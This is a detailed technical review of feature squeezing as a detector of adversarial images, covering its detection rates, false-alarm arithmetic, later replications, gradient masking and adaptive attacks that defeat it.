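|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 1.9997 | 1.3% |
| 3-bit | 1.7822 | 40.9% |
| 4-bit | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| 5-bit | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| Median 2×2 | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
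| Median 3×3 | 1.9431 | 48.6% |
| Non-local means 13-3-2 | 0.2910 | 49.0% |
| 5-bit, median 2×2 and non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 84.5% |

Rounding to 1 bit damages colour photographs so badly that more than 5% of legitimate images score close to the maximum of 2, and attacks can hardly score higher. Rounding to 5 bits barely disturbs legitimate images, but it doesn't undo most attacks. The 2×2 median filter works best because it reverses many attacks without damaging legitimate images too much.

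An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so the joint detector combines several squeezers by taking the maximum score:

$$\mathrm{score}^{joint} = \max\big(\mathrm{score}(x, x_{sq1}),\ \mathrm{score}(x, x_{sq2}),\ \dots\big).$$

Xu and colleagues assumed that different squeezers would suit different attacks and that the right one would produce the highest score. But using the maximum also means that a legitimate image is scored by whichever squeezer damages it most, which raises the shared threshold. With 5-bit rounding alone, an image is flagged when its score reaches 0.33, but in the joint detector the score has to reach 1.14. The higher threshold may be why the two extra squeezers improved the detection rate on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point over the median filter alone. They helped more on ImageNet, where the rate rose from 81.6% to 85.9%. On MNIST, adding a median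 filter to 1-bit rounding raised the rate from 90.3% to 98.2%. The researchers expected separate thresholds to work better but left that for future work.

### Detection rates

The test used the adversarial images from the earlier experiments on recovering correct labels, 100 for each attack, and an equal number of legitimate images. For CIFAR-10 this made 2,200 images. A random half was used to set the threshold and the other half to measure the results. As before, the attackers were static.

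| Dataset | Squeezers | Successful attacks detected | Failed attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median 2×2 | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, median 2×2, non-local means 13-3-2 | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, median 2×2, non-local means 11-3-4 | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

Xu and colleagues describe all three false positive rates as near 5%, but the ImageNet rate is two-thirds above that target. They had only about 450 legitimate ImageNet images to set the threshold. An operator whose system receives many legitimate inputs could set it more precisely.

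The probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate image was 99.44% on MNIST, 95.74% on CIFAR-10 and 94.24% on ImageNet. This probability does not depend on the detection threshold.

The overall detection rates are averages over attacks, and the rates for individual attacks varied widely. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector caught at least 98% of the images from each of the six Carlini-Wagner attacks, 77.4% from DeepFool, 55.0% from BIM and 20.8% from FGSM. On ImageNet, it caught 64.4% from BIM and 43.4% from FGSM. These figures come from small samples. The CIFAR-10 rate for FGSM matches 10 detections out of 48, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 34%.

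Attackers can choose which attack to use, so the detector's worst case matters more than its average. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled the model 85% of the time, and the detector missed 79% of those successes, so about two-thirds of all FGSM attempts succeeded without an alarm. The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at the next class fooled the model every time, but the detector caught all the test images it produced. An attacker who did not know about the detector would therefore have done better with FGSM, which needed the least computation of the attacks tested, than with this Carlini-Wagner attack, which needed around 500 times as much.

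### Why the simplest attacks get through

The detector misses an attack when the model misclassifies the squeezed image in the same way as the unsqueezed one, because the two predictions then agree. The earlier results on recovering labels allow a rough check of this. After 2×2 median filtering, the model classified 38% of the FGSM images on CIFAR-10 correctly, including the 15% it had classified correctly without the filter. Out of every 100 images, the filter therefore corrected the predictions for about 23 of the 85 successful attacks, or 27%. Used alone as a detector, it caught 18.8%. For BIM, the filter corrected about 52% and detected 55.0%.

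The question is then why squeezing so often fails to undo FGSM and BIM. Xu and colleagues suspected larger perturbations, but that explanation does not fit BIM on CIFAR-10. Another possible reason is that both attacks use the allowed perturbation to raise the model's loss as much as possible, instead of finding the smallest change that works. This may leave an image well inside the wrong class, where a small disturbance no longer changes the prediction. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, including an iterative form of FGSM and a Carlini-Wagner attack, readily got past the joint detectors for MNIST and CIFAR-10 when run at greater strength, with little visible distortion. This result is consistent with either explanation.

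### Choosing the squeezers

The threshold depends only on legitimate images, but the choice of squeezers also depends on the attacks. Xu and colleagues tried several combinations on each dataset and reported the one with the best results across all the attacks tested. An operator facing unknown attacks cannot choose squeezers this way, so the published rates are somewhat optimistic.

The effect on CIFAR-10 is probably small for these eleven attacks, since the median filter alone did almost as well as the winning combination, but it could be much larger for new attacks. Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, measured it by choosing the squeezers on examples from one attack and then testing them on all 23 attacks in their study. They scored each detector from 0 to 100, using a weighted average of its detection rate and the share of legitimate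 images it let through. On Fashion-MNIST, squeezing scored 82.13 when they chose the settings using every attack, 54.44 using only DeepFool, and 38.80 using only a Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10 the score ranged from 5.10, where the detector caught less than 2% of the adversarial examples, to 66.68.

### Comparison with MagNet

MagNet, the defence most similar to feature squeezing, filters images with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them. Xu and colleagues set up MagNet as its designers described and ran it on their own models and attacks. They then adjusted their detector's threshold until both methods had the same false positive rate.

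| Dataset | False positive rate | Attacks counted | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | all | 69.08% | 91.77% |
| MNIST | 0.40% | successful only | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | all | 60.87% | 50.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | successful only | 61.88% | 50.46% |

MagNet was clearly better on MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10.

Lowering the false positive rate also reduced the detection of successful attacks. On MNIST, lowering the rate from 3.98% to 0.40% reduced detection from 98.15% to 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 4.93% to 1.28% reduced detection from 84.53% to 61.88%.

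### How many alarms are real

Half of the images in these tests were attacks. In ordinary use the share would be far smaller, and most alarms would then be false. If a fraction $p$ of inputs are attacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a service using the CIFAR-10 detector receives 100,000 images a day and one in 1,000 is a successful attack. The detector catches about 85 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 4.93% of the 99,900 legitimate images, or about 4,925, so only 1.7% of its alarms are correct.

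| Detector setting | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 inputs is an attack | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3.98% false positives | 2.4% | 19.9% |
| MNIST, 0.40% false positives | 16.5% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4.93% false positives | 1.7% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.28% false positives | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, 8.33% false positives | 1.0% | 9.4% |

With the original CIFAR-10 threshold, about 5.5% of inputs would have to be attacks for half of the alarms to be correct. Xu and colleagues said they capped false positives instead of maximising accuracy because real traffic is mostly benign, but they did not work out what a 5% cap implies.

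Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Asking a user to upload another photograph is a minor inconvenience, but having a person review 5,000 images a day to find 85 attacks is a lot of work. One use that Xu and colleagues suggest is an autonomous drone that returns to its base when it detects an attack. If the drone classified one image per second and 4.93% of legitimate images triggered alarms, it would receive a false alarm about every 20 seconds on average, so it would have to wait for repeated alarms before turning back.

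### What failed attacks give away

The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of the adversarial images that had not fooled the model. The rate is lower than for successful attacks because the model's answer was already correct, so squeezing had less to change. The rate is very uncertain on the two colour datasets because only about 25 attacks failed on each, and about half of those were in the test portion.

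Xu and colleagues argue that such alarms matter when an attacker needs only one success, as with a malicious program that has to get past a malware detector once. If the attacker sends many trial inputs to an online service, the operator can notice the failures and block the account before one succeeds.

A single alarm is weak evidence of an attack. At the CIFAR-10 rates, and treating inputs as independent, an attacker who sends ten failed attempts has a 92% chance of setting off at least one alarm, but 40% of honest users who send ten images each would also set off at least one. Counting alarms over a longer period works better. Out of 100 inputs, an attacker would trigger about 22 alarms and an honest user about 5, give or take 2. Real attempts are often small variations on one image, so their alarms would be less independent than this calculation assumes.

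Counting alarms is more useful against a black-box attacker, who learns by querying the service, than against someone with a copy of the model, who can run all the trials privately and submit only the final image. The static attackers in these experiments had such a copy, so the operator would never have seen most of their failed attempts.

### Later tests by other researchers

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits feature squeezing with high accuracy and few false positives. Independent tests have confirmed this for handwritten digits but not for colour images. Most of these tests come from papers that propose a competing detector, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the ones they compare it with.

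Feldsar and colleagues proposed detectors that compare a neural network with simpler models trained to imitate it. They used 23 attacks, of which 12 alter each image separately and 11 add one universal perturbation to many images. They made 1,000 adversarial images with each attack, used 300 to choose the detectors' settings and kept 700 for testing. They set every threshold to give 5% false positives on the training images.

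| Dataset and model | Squeezing: attacks detected | Squeezing: false positives | MagNet: attacks detected | MagNet: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SimpleNet | 97.09% | 3.02% | 100.00% | 5.32% |
| MNIST, DualPath | 99.27% | 5.52% | 97.12% | 5.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DualPath | 62.41% | 4.45% | 91.67% | 7.27% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 39.15% | 3.04% | 79.36% | 7.29% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing detected 96.05% of Carlini-Wagner images and 93.86% of DeepFool images, in line with or better than the original results. It detected at most 3.16% of FGSM images and no BIM or PGD images. Zero is below the false positive rate, so squeezing changed the model's predictions less on BIM and PGD images than on ordinary photographs.

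Feldsar and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original CIFAR-10 result despite using the same settings and model. They suggest the two groups generated their adversarial examples from different outputs of the network, one before and one after the final conversion to probabilities. The size of the perturbations seems a more obvious reason. Feldsar and colleagues' FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks changed pixels by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, whereas Xu and colleagues used 0.016 for FGSM and 0.008 for BIM. The disagreement is also smaller than Feldsar and colleagues imply. They quote 83.6% as the original paper's average for attacks of this kind, but it is the 2×2 median filter's average over all eleven attacks. The filter's rates for FGSM and BIM were 18.8% and 55.0%.

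Larger perturbations are sometimes easier to detect. On Fashion-MNIST, the detection rate for BIM rose from 83.83% at a budget of 0.1 to 97.92% at 0.3, and the rates for FGSM and PGD also rose. The weak results were for attacks that seek small changes, with detection rates of 42.88% for Carlini-Wagner and 23.80% for DeepFool. An operator therefore cannot assume that squeezing will miss the same attacks on another dataset.

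The most recent test is in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026), which compares feature squeezing and other methods with its own detector. That detector compares how an image relates to its neighbours in two representations, one from a neural network and one made by rounding pixels to scaled prime numbers. The table gives the share of images, legitimate and attacked, that each detector classified correctly. The model was a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, trained on CIFAR-10.

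| Attack | Feature squeezing | Kaul and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| Square (random search using only the model's outputs) | 88.5% | 97.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 86.0% | 97.0% |
| AutoAttack (a standard set of strong attacks) | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| PGD | 74.4% | 97.8% |
| Patch (a conspicuous altered area) | 67.8% | 98.0% |
| FGSM | 60.9% | 98.0% |
| Universal perturbation | 53.7% | 97.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 51.7% | 85.7% |
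| Frequency-based changes | 50.0% | 95.1% |

Squeezing was almost useless against the last three, since guessing would give 50% if half the images were attacks. Smoothing filters do little to an image that is already blurred, which explains the result for blur. FGSM was again harder to detect than the Carlini-Wagner attack. The PGD result differs greatly from that of Feldsar and colleagues, who found that squeezing caught nothing on the same dataset. Published rates for this defence therefore vary widely between experimental set-ups.

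Kaul and colleagues also tested three attacks published in 2023 and 2024, on both the ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Squeezing scored between 0.46 and 0.62 on these attacks, while their own detector scored between 0.93 and 0.98. If half the images are attacks, a detector that flags every image scores 0.67. Squeezing did at least as well on the transformer as on the ResNet-18 for each of these attacks, so the newer type of network does not explain its low scores.

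The detector is harder to extend to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in free text and have no short list of class probabilities to compare. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) calls feature squeezing one of the best-established methods of its kind, but says that such methods apply only to image classifiers. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the detector by replacing the L1 distance with the change in the marks given to the model's answer when the image is transformed. The adapted detector performed about equally well against the paper's new attack and another attack, CAA. However, marking an answer requires knowing the correct one, so an operator could use this method in a benchmark but not on live inputs.

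## What squeezing hides, and from whom

Squeezing removes exact feature values from the copy of an input that goes to the model. Whether it hides them from an attacker depends on the attacker's access. Someone who uploads an image has the file, so they know every exact value, and if they know the rounding rule they can also compute every squeezed value. Without the rule, they cannot tell where the boundaries between rounded values lie. An attacker may not know the exact values if they see only the squeezed copy, or if the defender computes the features from the input they submit.

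### What the model loses

Rounding to 4 bits groups the 256 levels of an 8-bit pixel value (0 to 255) into 16 cells. For example, every level from 94 to 110 becomes 0.400. Fourteen of the cells hold 17 levels each, and the cells for black and white hold 9 each.

Squeezing a value from 256 equally likely levels to 16 reduces its information from 8 bits to at most 4. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each), so its capacity falls from 24,576 bits to 12,288.

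These figures measure the model's loss. To see why they do not measure the attacker's, let $X$ be the original level of a pixel and $Q(X)$ its squeezed value, and write $H(A \mid B)$ for the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $B$. If all 256 levels are equally likely, then

$$H(X \mid Q(X)) \approx 4.02 \quad\text{and}\quad H(Q(X) \mid X) = 0 .$$

The quantity on the left is the uncertainty of a model that receives only the squeezed value. The quantity on the right is the uncertainty of an attacker who has the original and knows the rule, and it is zero because a fixed rule always gives the same output for the same input. Rounding happens on the defender's computer after the attacker submits the image, so it doesn't change the attacker's own copy.

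In the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, even the model receives the exact values, because it classifies the original image as well as the squeezed copies. The model loses them completely only if a defender squeezes every input and discards the original.

### What an attacker may not know

Suppose an attacker knows that the defender rounds pixels but not to how many bits. At 4 bits, level 110 rounds to 0.400 and level 111 to 0.467, so rounding enlarges a change of one level. At 5 bits, both levels round to the same value, so the change disappears. The attacker therefore cannot tell which changes rounding will enlarge and which it will remove.

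The attacker lacks only a little information about the rule. There are seven bit depths below 8, so if all seven are equally likely, the attacker is missing log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, for the whole image, because the same rule applies to every pixel. Xu and colleagues tested five bit depths, two median filters and four versions of non-local means on CIFAR-10. Choosing one of each type gives 40 combinations, or 5.3 bits. An attacker could try them all, or learn something about the rule from the system's answers. Using new random values for each input would leave the attacker more to guess.

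An attacker who doesn't know where the edges are can also cross them by making larger changes. At 4 bits, no cell holds more than 17 levels, so moving a pixel by 17 levels always changes its squeezed value. This distorts the image somewhat more than an attack that uses the rule. The difference may matter for a photograph, where 17 levels is about twice the common limit of 8/255.

Xu and colleagues, discussing how to make the squeezer unpredictable, write that the adversary's search "requires knowledge of the exact squeezing operation". This is true for an attacker who wants to compute the detection score while searching, but it is too strong as a general statement. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* shows that existing attacks can get past the detector when run at greater strength.

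Someone who sees only squeezed images, for example in an archive where the defender stores rounded copies, cannot recover the exact original values. From a stored value of 0.400 they can infer only that the original level was between 94 and 110. This hides fine detail but not the content of the picture, because, as Xu and colleagues note, people can hardly distinguish a 4-bit photograph from the original. Hiding exact values also matters little for adversarial examples, because their makers normally supply the input themselves.

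Features that the defender computes are a more important case. Drebin, the Android malware detector that Demontis and colleagues studied, applies a function $\Phi$ to an app file $z$ to get the features $x = \Phi(z)$. The attacker controls $z$ and may not know $x$. But $\Phi$ is a fixed rule, so an attacker who has it can compute every feature exactly. Drebin's designers built it to run on the phone, so $\Phi$ is hard to hide from anyone who owns a phone.

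If the defender manages to keep $\Phi$ secret, the attacker lacks the exact values with or without a squeezer. Squeezing would add nothing in Drebin, because every feature is already 0 or 1 and rounding to one bit leaves it unchanged. A squeezer could coarsen other malware features, such as the number of times a program calls some function.

### What rounding does to gradients

Rounding also affects how an attacker can search for adversarial examples. A graph of the squeezed value against the original is a staircase, so its slope is zero inside each cell and undefined at the edges, where the value jumps.

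Suppose the defender squeezes every input, so that the model receives $z = Q(x)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} J\big(g(Q(x)), y\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} \cdot Q'(x_j) .$$

The factor $\partial J/\partial z_j$ may be large, but $Q'(x_j)$ is zero, so the product is zero. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so it returns the original image. BIM also leaves the image unchanged.

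The attack has failed, but adversarial examples may still exist. For example, a model might classify a one-pixel image as A if the squeezed value is below 0.45 and as B otherwise. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to 0.400, so the model answers A. Moving the pixel to 0.44 makes it round to 0.467, which changes the answer to B. This change of 0.02 is enough to fool the model, even though the gradient at 0.42 is zero.

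The other squeezers do not hide gradients. A median filter outputs one of the pixels in its window, so a small change to that pixel changes the output by the same amount. Non-local means computes a weighted average, which also responds to small changes. The CIFAR-10 detector therefore hides gradients in only one of its three squeezed branches, and the branch that classifies the original image also has ordinary gradients.

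The static attackers that Xu and colleagues tested computed gradients on the bare model, without rounding, so missing gradients cannot explain the reported detection rates. The flat steps created by rounding become an obstacle only when an attacker tries to fool the model and keep the detection score low at the same time.

### Why gradient masking is not robustness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls gradient masking "shattered gradients" when the gradients are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence includes a step with no usable slope. It lists bit-depth reduction among the defences it circumvented.

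The CIFAR-10 results of Chen and colleagues show that such a defence can look far stronger than it is. Plain FGSM would return every image unaltered, so a naive test of 4-bit rounding would give 92.71% accuracy under attack, the same as on unaltered images. Chen and colleagues reduced accuracy to 6.72% by using a smooth approximation of the staircase to compute gradients.

Thermometer encoding, a defence presented at the ICLR conference in 2018, is closely related to rounding. It writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the encoding's designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack with a budget of 0.031. A better attack reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

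In the original evaluation of thermometer encoding, adversarial images made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. More information should never make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack must have been failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Other signs of this kind of failure are that an attack with no limit on the perturbation does not always succeed, or that random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

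Xu and colleagues class feature squeezing as an input transformation, separately from gradient masking, and cite Papernot and others' conclusion that hiding gradients is bound to have limited success because attacks transfer between models. But they treat the missing gradients as an advantage. They criticise MagNet because an attacker can differentiate through the whole system, and point out that rounding forces an attacker to restart the search several times. Rounding does make that attack slower and less predictable, but this is a much weaker benefit than removing adversarial examples.

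### A smaller search space

Xu and colleagues claimed that squeezing shrinks the attacker's search space, not that it relies on secrecy, and a review by Wiyatno and colleagues likewise describes it as shrinking a large attack surface. Experiments can test the difference by revealing the squeezing rule to the attacker. Protection that depends on hiding the rule would then fail, but knowing where the edges between squeezed values lie does not help an attacker if no change within the budget can move a pixel across one.

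Xu and colleagues write that 1-bit rounding leaves handwritten digits with a feature space 1/128th the size of the original. This is correct for one pixel, which goes from 256 levels to 2. But an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the number of possible images falls from $256^{784}$ to $2^{784}$, a factor of $128^{784}$, or about $10^{1652}$. Their figure of 1/2,097,152 for colour images is also per pixel.

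About $10^{236}$ black-and-white images remain after squeezing, but this total is a poor guide to safety. Safety depends on how many squeezed images an attacker can reach from a given starting image, and on whether the model misclassifies any of them. The correction therefore may not strengthen the paper's case as much as it seems to.

This rough count of an attacker's options is for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 4-bit rounding and a budget of 2/255, and it assumes that pixel values are evenly spread. Rounding has 15 edges with two levels in reach on each side, so 60 of the 256 levels can cross an edge. That is about 720 of the image's 3,072 values. Each of these can take two squeezed values, so the attacker can choose from $2^{720}$, or about $10^{217}$, squeezed images. Without rounding, there would be about $10^{2147}$. Rounding removes nearly all of the options but still leaves far more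 than anyone could check.

Chen and colleagues made a similar count on real data. In the median MNIST digit, rounded to two levels, only 47 of the 784 pixels could change cells, which leaves $2^{47}$ possible results, or about 140 trillion. (They give the number as 47, but their formula multiplies the options for each pixel.) In the median CIFAR-10 image, with colours rounded to the nearest of 300, they estimated $300^{276}$ possible results, or about $10^{684}$.

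They also explain why some of those results are likely to be misclassified. An ordinary network has small regions of wrong answers close to almost every image. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each image is a single pixel with a value from 0 to 1, and that this range is divided into 100 equal stripes that alternate between two classes. With 16 levels, each level covers about six stripes, so the classifier cannot tell the classes apart. With 100 levels it can, but a change of 0.01 then moves the pixel into the next stripe. This example exaggerates the conflict between accuracy and robustness in real images.

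In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) searched for adversarial examples at every bit depth from 1 to 8. They started from 100 random MNIST test images, kept the ones the model classified correctly, and looked for changes that still fooled the model after rounding. The attacker knew the model and the rounding rule. The table gives some of their results.

| Bits per pixel | Images successfully attacked | Average L2 distance |
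|---|---|---|
| 8 (no rounding) | 100% | 1.38 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.39 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 99% | 1.69 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.86 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 divides the number of possible digit images by about $10^{944}$, yet the attacker needed a perturbation of almost exactly the same size. Only 1-bit rounding made a large difference, nearly tripling the distance from 1.38 to 3.86. Spread evenly over the image, that would be an increase from about 0.05 to 0.14 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 3 bits raised the average distance from 0.214 to 0.945, which He and colleagues still considered imperceptible. Smaller perturbations may exist, since their search partly relied on luck. These experiments tested rounding alone, not the detector that compares predictions.

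Very coarse rounding helps on CIFAR-10, even against an informed attacker, but it has a drawback. Chen and colleagues tested several numbers of levels with a perturbation budget of 2/255, and also retrained the model on rounded images.

| Levels per value | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Unaltered, after retraining | Under attack, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | – | – |
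| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% | 94.81% | 6.10% |
| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 80.38% | 46.44% |

These results are some of the best evidence for the search-space claim on colour images. With 8 levels and retraining, accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 3 percentage points, while accuracy under attack rose by 24 points. But the model still misclassified most of the attacked images, and a stronger attack could only lower accuracy under attack. Feature squeezing doesn't change the model, so the relevant columns are those without retraining.

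Because squeezing leaves fewer possible images, Chen and colleagues could guarantee that some handwritten digits were safe from attacks within a given budget. For each test image, they listed every squeezed image that an attacker could reach within the budget and ran the classifier on all of them. If every answer is correct, no attack within that budget can succeed. With two levels fitted to the data and a budget of 0.1, they certified 96.43% of 10,000 test digits. They certified 24.96% at 0.2 and 4.31% at 0.3, mostly because the lists became too long to check. An image that they could not certify may still be safe.

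On these digits, the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the rounding levels and every pixel, so rounding protects the model without relying on secrecy.

### What follows for different attackers

If the protection came from secrecy, an attacker who learned the rounding rule would defeat it on both digits and photographs. If it comes from the smaller space of possible inputs, rounding should still help against that attacker on digits when the perturbation budget is modest, but help little on photographs. If it came from gradient masking, informed attackers would fail at first, then succeed once they found a substitute for the missing gradient.

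When attackers change the object from which features are extracted, as with malware, knowing the exact feature values helps them plan small changes but matters less if they can make large ones. Suppose a detector rounds a count of function calls to the nearest ten. Adding ten calls changes the rounded count whatever the original was. Squeezing should therefore stop only changes too small to alter the rounded value. Keeping feature extraction secret should make attackers work harder without stopping them, since Demontis and colleagues assume that an attacker with less reliable knowledge of the classifier needs to modify the malware more.

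An attacker who uses a surrogate model lacks the target's parameters but still has the exact input values. If the surrogate contains no rounding, its gradients are intact, so gradient masking should offer little protection. The perturbation still has to survive the target's squeezer, and larger changes are more likely to do so. If the defender squeezes every input, all of the target's outputs reflect the rounding, and a surrogate trained on them should partly reproduce its effects. In the detector of Xu and colleagues, accepted inputs receive the output for the original image, so the squeezer affects only which inputs the system rejects.

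## Attackers who know the squeezer

A 1-bit squeezer rounds each pixel to black or white at a cut-off of 0.5, so an attacker who knows the cut-off can place pixels just to either side of it. The plain grey image that Xu and colleagues describe, with pixels at 0.49 and 0.51, can therefore round to any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

An attacker who knows a 1-bit squeezer's cut-off can flip any pixel of a black-and-white digit by changing it by at most 0.51. With an L∞ budget of 0.51, the attacker can therefore turn the rounded image into any other, including a clean digit of another class, so the squeezer gives no protection when used alone. Knowing the cut-off also helps with smaller budgets. Only changes that move a pixel across the cut-off affect the rounded image, so the attacker can concentrate on pixels near it, which are common in photographs but rare in handwritten digits.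 A pixel at 0.45 needs a change of just over 0.05 to become white, while a black one needs 0.5.

The detector catches the grey image because it also runs the model on the unrounded version. Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.99 for the rounded image, which shows a clear 7, but only 0.10 for the grey one. The other digits' probabilities must then differ by at least 0.89 in total, so the detection score is at least 1.78, far above the MNIST threshold of 0.0029. To pass, the attacker would need a grey image that the model already classifies as a 7 with almost the same confidence.

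An attacker who knows about the detector therefore has to satisfy two conditions with one image $x'$:

$$g(x') \text{ gives a wrong class} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{score}^{joint}(x') \leq \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. In practice, the model has to make nearly the same mistake on the original image and on every squeezed copy. Xu and colleagues call this a much harder problem than finding an ordinary adversarial example. The main question is how much larger the perturbation has to be.

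### Searching for an image that meets both conditions

He and colleagues attacked an early version of the detector in 2017, with full knowledge of the model and the squeezers. They started from the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for an image that minimises a sum of two terms, the squared size of the perturbation and a penalty that stays high until the model makes a mistake. To deal with the detector, they ran two copies of the model side by side, one on the image itself and one on the image after median filtering. In outline, the search minimised

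$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(P(x') + P(m(x'))\big),$$

where $P$ is the penalty, $m$ is the median filter and $c$ sets how much a mistake is worth compared with a smaller perturbation. The median filter has usable gradients, so the optimiser could work on both copies at once.

The attackers left rounding out of the gradient calculation because it has no useful gradient. They still rounded each candidate image and included the result in the detection score. They kept only images that fooled the model and scored below 0.3076, the threshold that Xu and colleagues had found best for MNIST at the time. The search had no direct guidance on how to survive rounding, but it tried enough candidates to find some that did.

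It succeeded on every image tried, on both datasets. The table gives the average L2 distance, with the distances for single squeezers for comparison.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median 2×2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1-bit on MNIST, 3-bit on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Joint detector with both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter added almost no protection once the attacker included it in the search, because a perturbation no larger than before was enough. On CIFAR-10, the filter alone had caught 83.6% of the successful static attacks, nearly as many as the best combination of squeezers, but that result depended on the attacker not knowing about it. On MNIST, a larger 5×5 filter even reduced the average perturbation distance to 0.612, less than half the undefended figure, perhaps because the filter had already erased much of the digit.

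On CIFAR-10, the joint detector appears to be easier to fool than 3-bit rounding alone, which makes little sense. An adversarial image that passes the detector must normally fool the model after rounding too, so it should need at least as large a perturbation as one that only has to defeat rounding. The likely explanation is that the search against rounding alone missed smaller perturbations, and that gradients from the median-filtered copy happened to lead to some of them. The 0.945 figure therefore overstates the protection that rounding gives.

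A distance of 0.601, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each value by about 0.011, or three steps on the 256-level scale, which is too little for anyone to notice. The attack images had an average detection score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for the original photographs, and a lower score means an image is less likely to be flagged as adversarial.

The MNIST result is more debatable. He and colleagues describe a distance of 4.76 as still very small, but turning about 23 black pixels fully white produces the same distance, and a change that size can visibly alter a digit made of thin strokes. If squeezing resists informed attackers at all, it does so on these images.

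The search against rounding relied partly on luck, so He and colleagues also tried a method that works on rounded images. For each pixel, it adjusts the probabilities of the permitted brightness levels instead of the brightness itself, which restores usable gradients. This method also fooled the model on every digit after 1-bit rounding, but the average distance was 7.49, compared with 3.86 for the search. Part of the increase is unavoidable because the method produces rounded images, and rounding a digit to 1 bit alone moves it by 2.57.

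To test more broadly whether several weak defences add up to a strong one, He and colleagues also combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10. Flagging an image whenever at least one detector did so increased the average distance only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another that the attacker had not considered in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Combining defences helps most when they fail on different images, and these detectors frequently failed on the same ones.

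### The reply from Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it against the detector in their final paper, using their own MNIST model and lowering the threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029. The attack now succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as a success, on 44% when the target was the next class, and on 24% when it was the least likely class. They attributed the drop in success rate to the different model and the much smaller threshold.

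Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit. In the successful adversarial images, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79, 0.89 and 0.88 for the three goals, and some of the digits were unrecognisable. The researchers therefore clipped every change to 0.3, the limit many MNIST papers use. The success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for both targeted ones.

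Success rates are weak evidence about robustness unless there is a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, because an unlimited attacker could submit a picture of a different digit. This also undermines the rates of 68%, 44% and 24%. The detector's false positive rate was 3.98%, so a genuine digit of the target class would pass about 96% of the time. An unlimited attack that succeeds only 24% of the time does worse than swapping the pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats an unlimited attack that falls short of 100% as a sign that the attack needs improvement, so these rates mostly measure the weakness of the attack's search.

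The clipped results have a different problem, which is that clipping undoes almost every change that had survived rounding. Nearly all pixels in a digit start close to black or white. If the attack raises a black pixel to 0.8, the pixel rounds to white, but clipping the change to 0.3 leaves the pixel at 0.3, which rounds back to black. The rounded copy returns to something like the original digit, and the model usually classifies it correctly. If the model still misclassifies the unrounded copy, the two predictions disagree and the detector raises an alarm. A success rate near zero was therefore almost guaranteed, whether or not adversarial examples existed within the limit.

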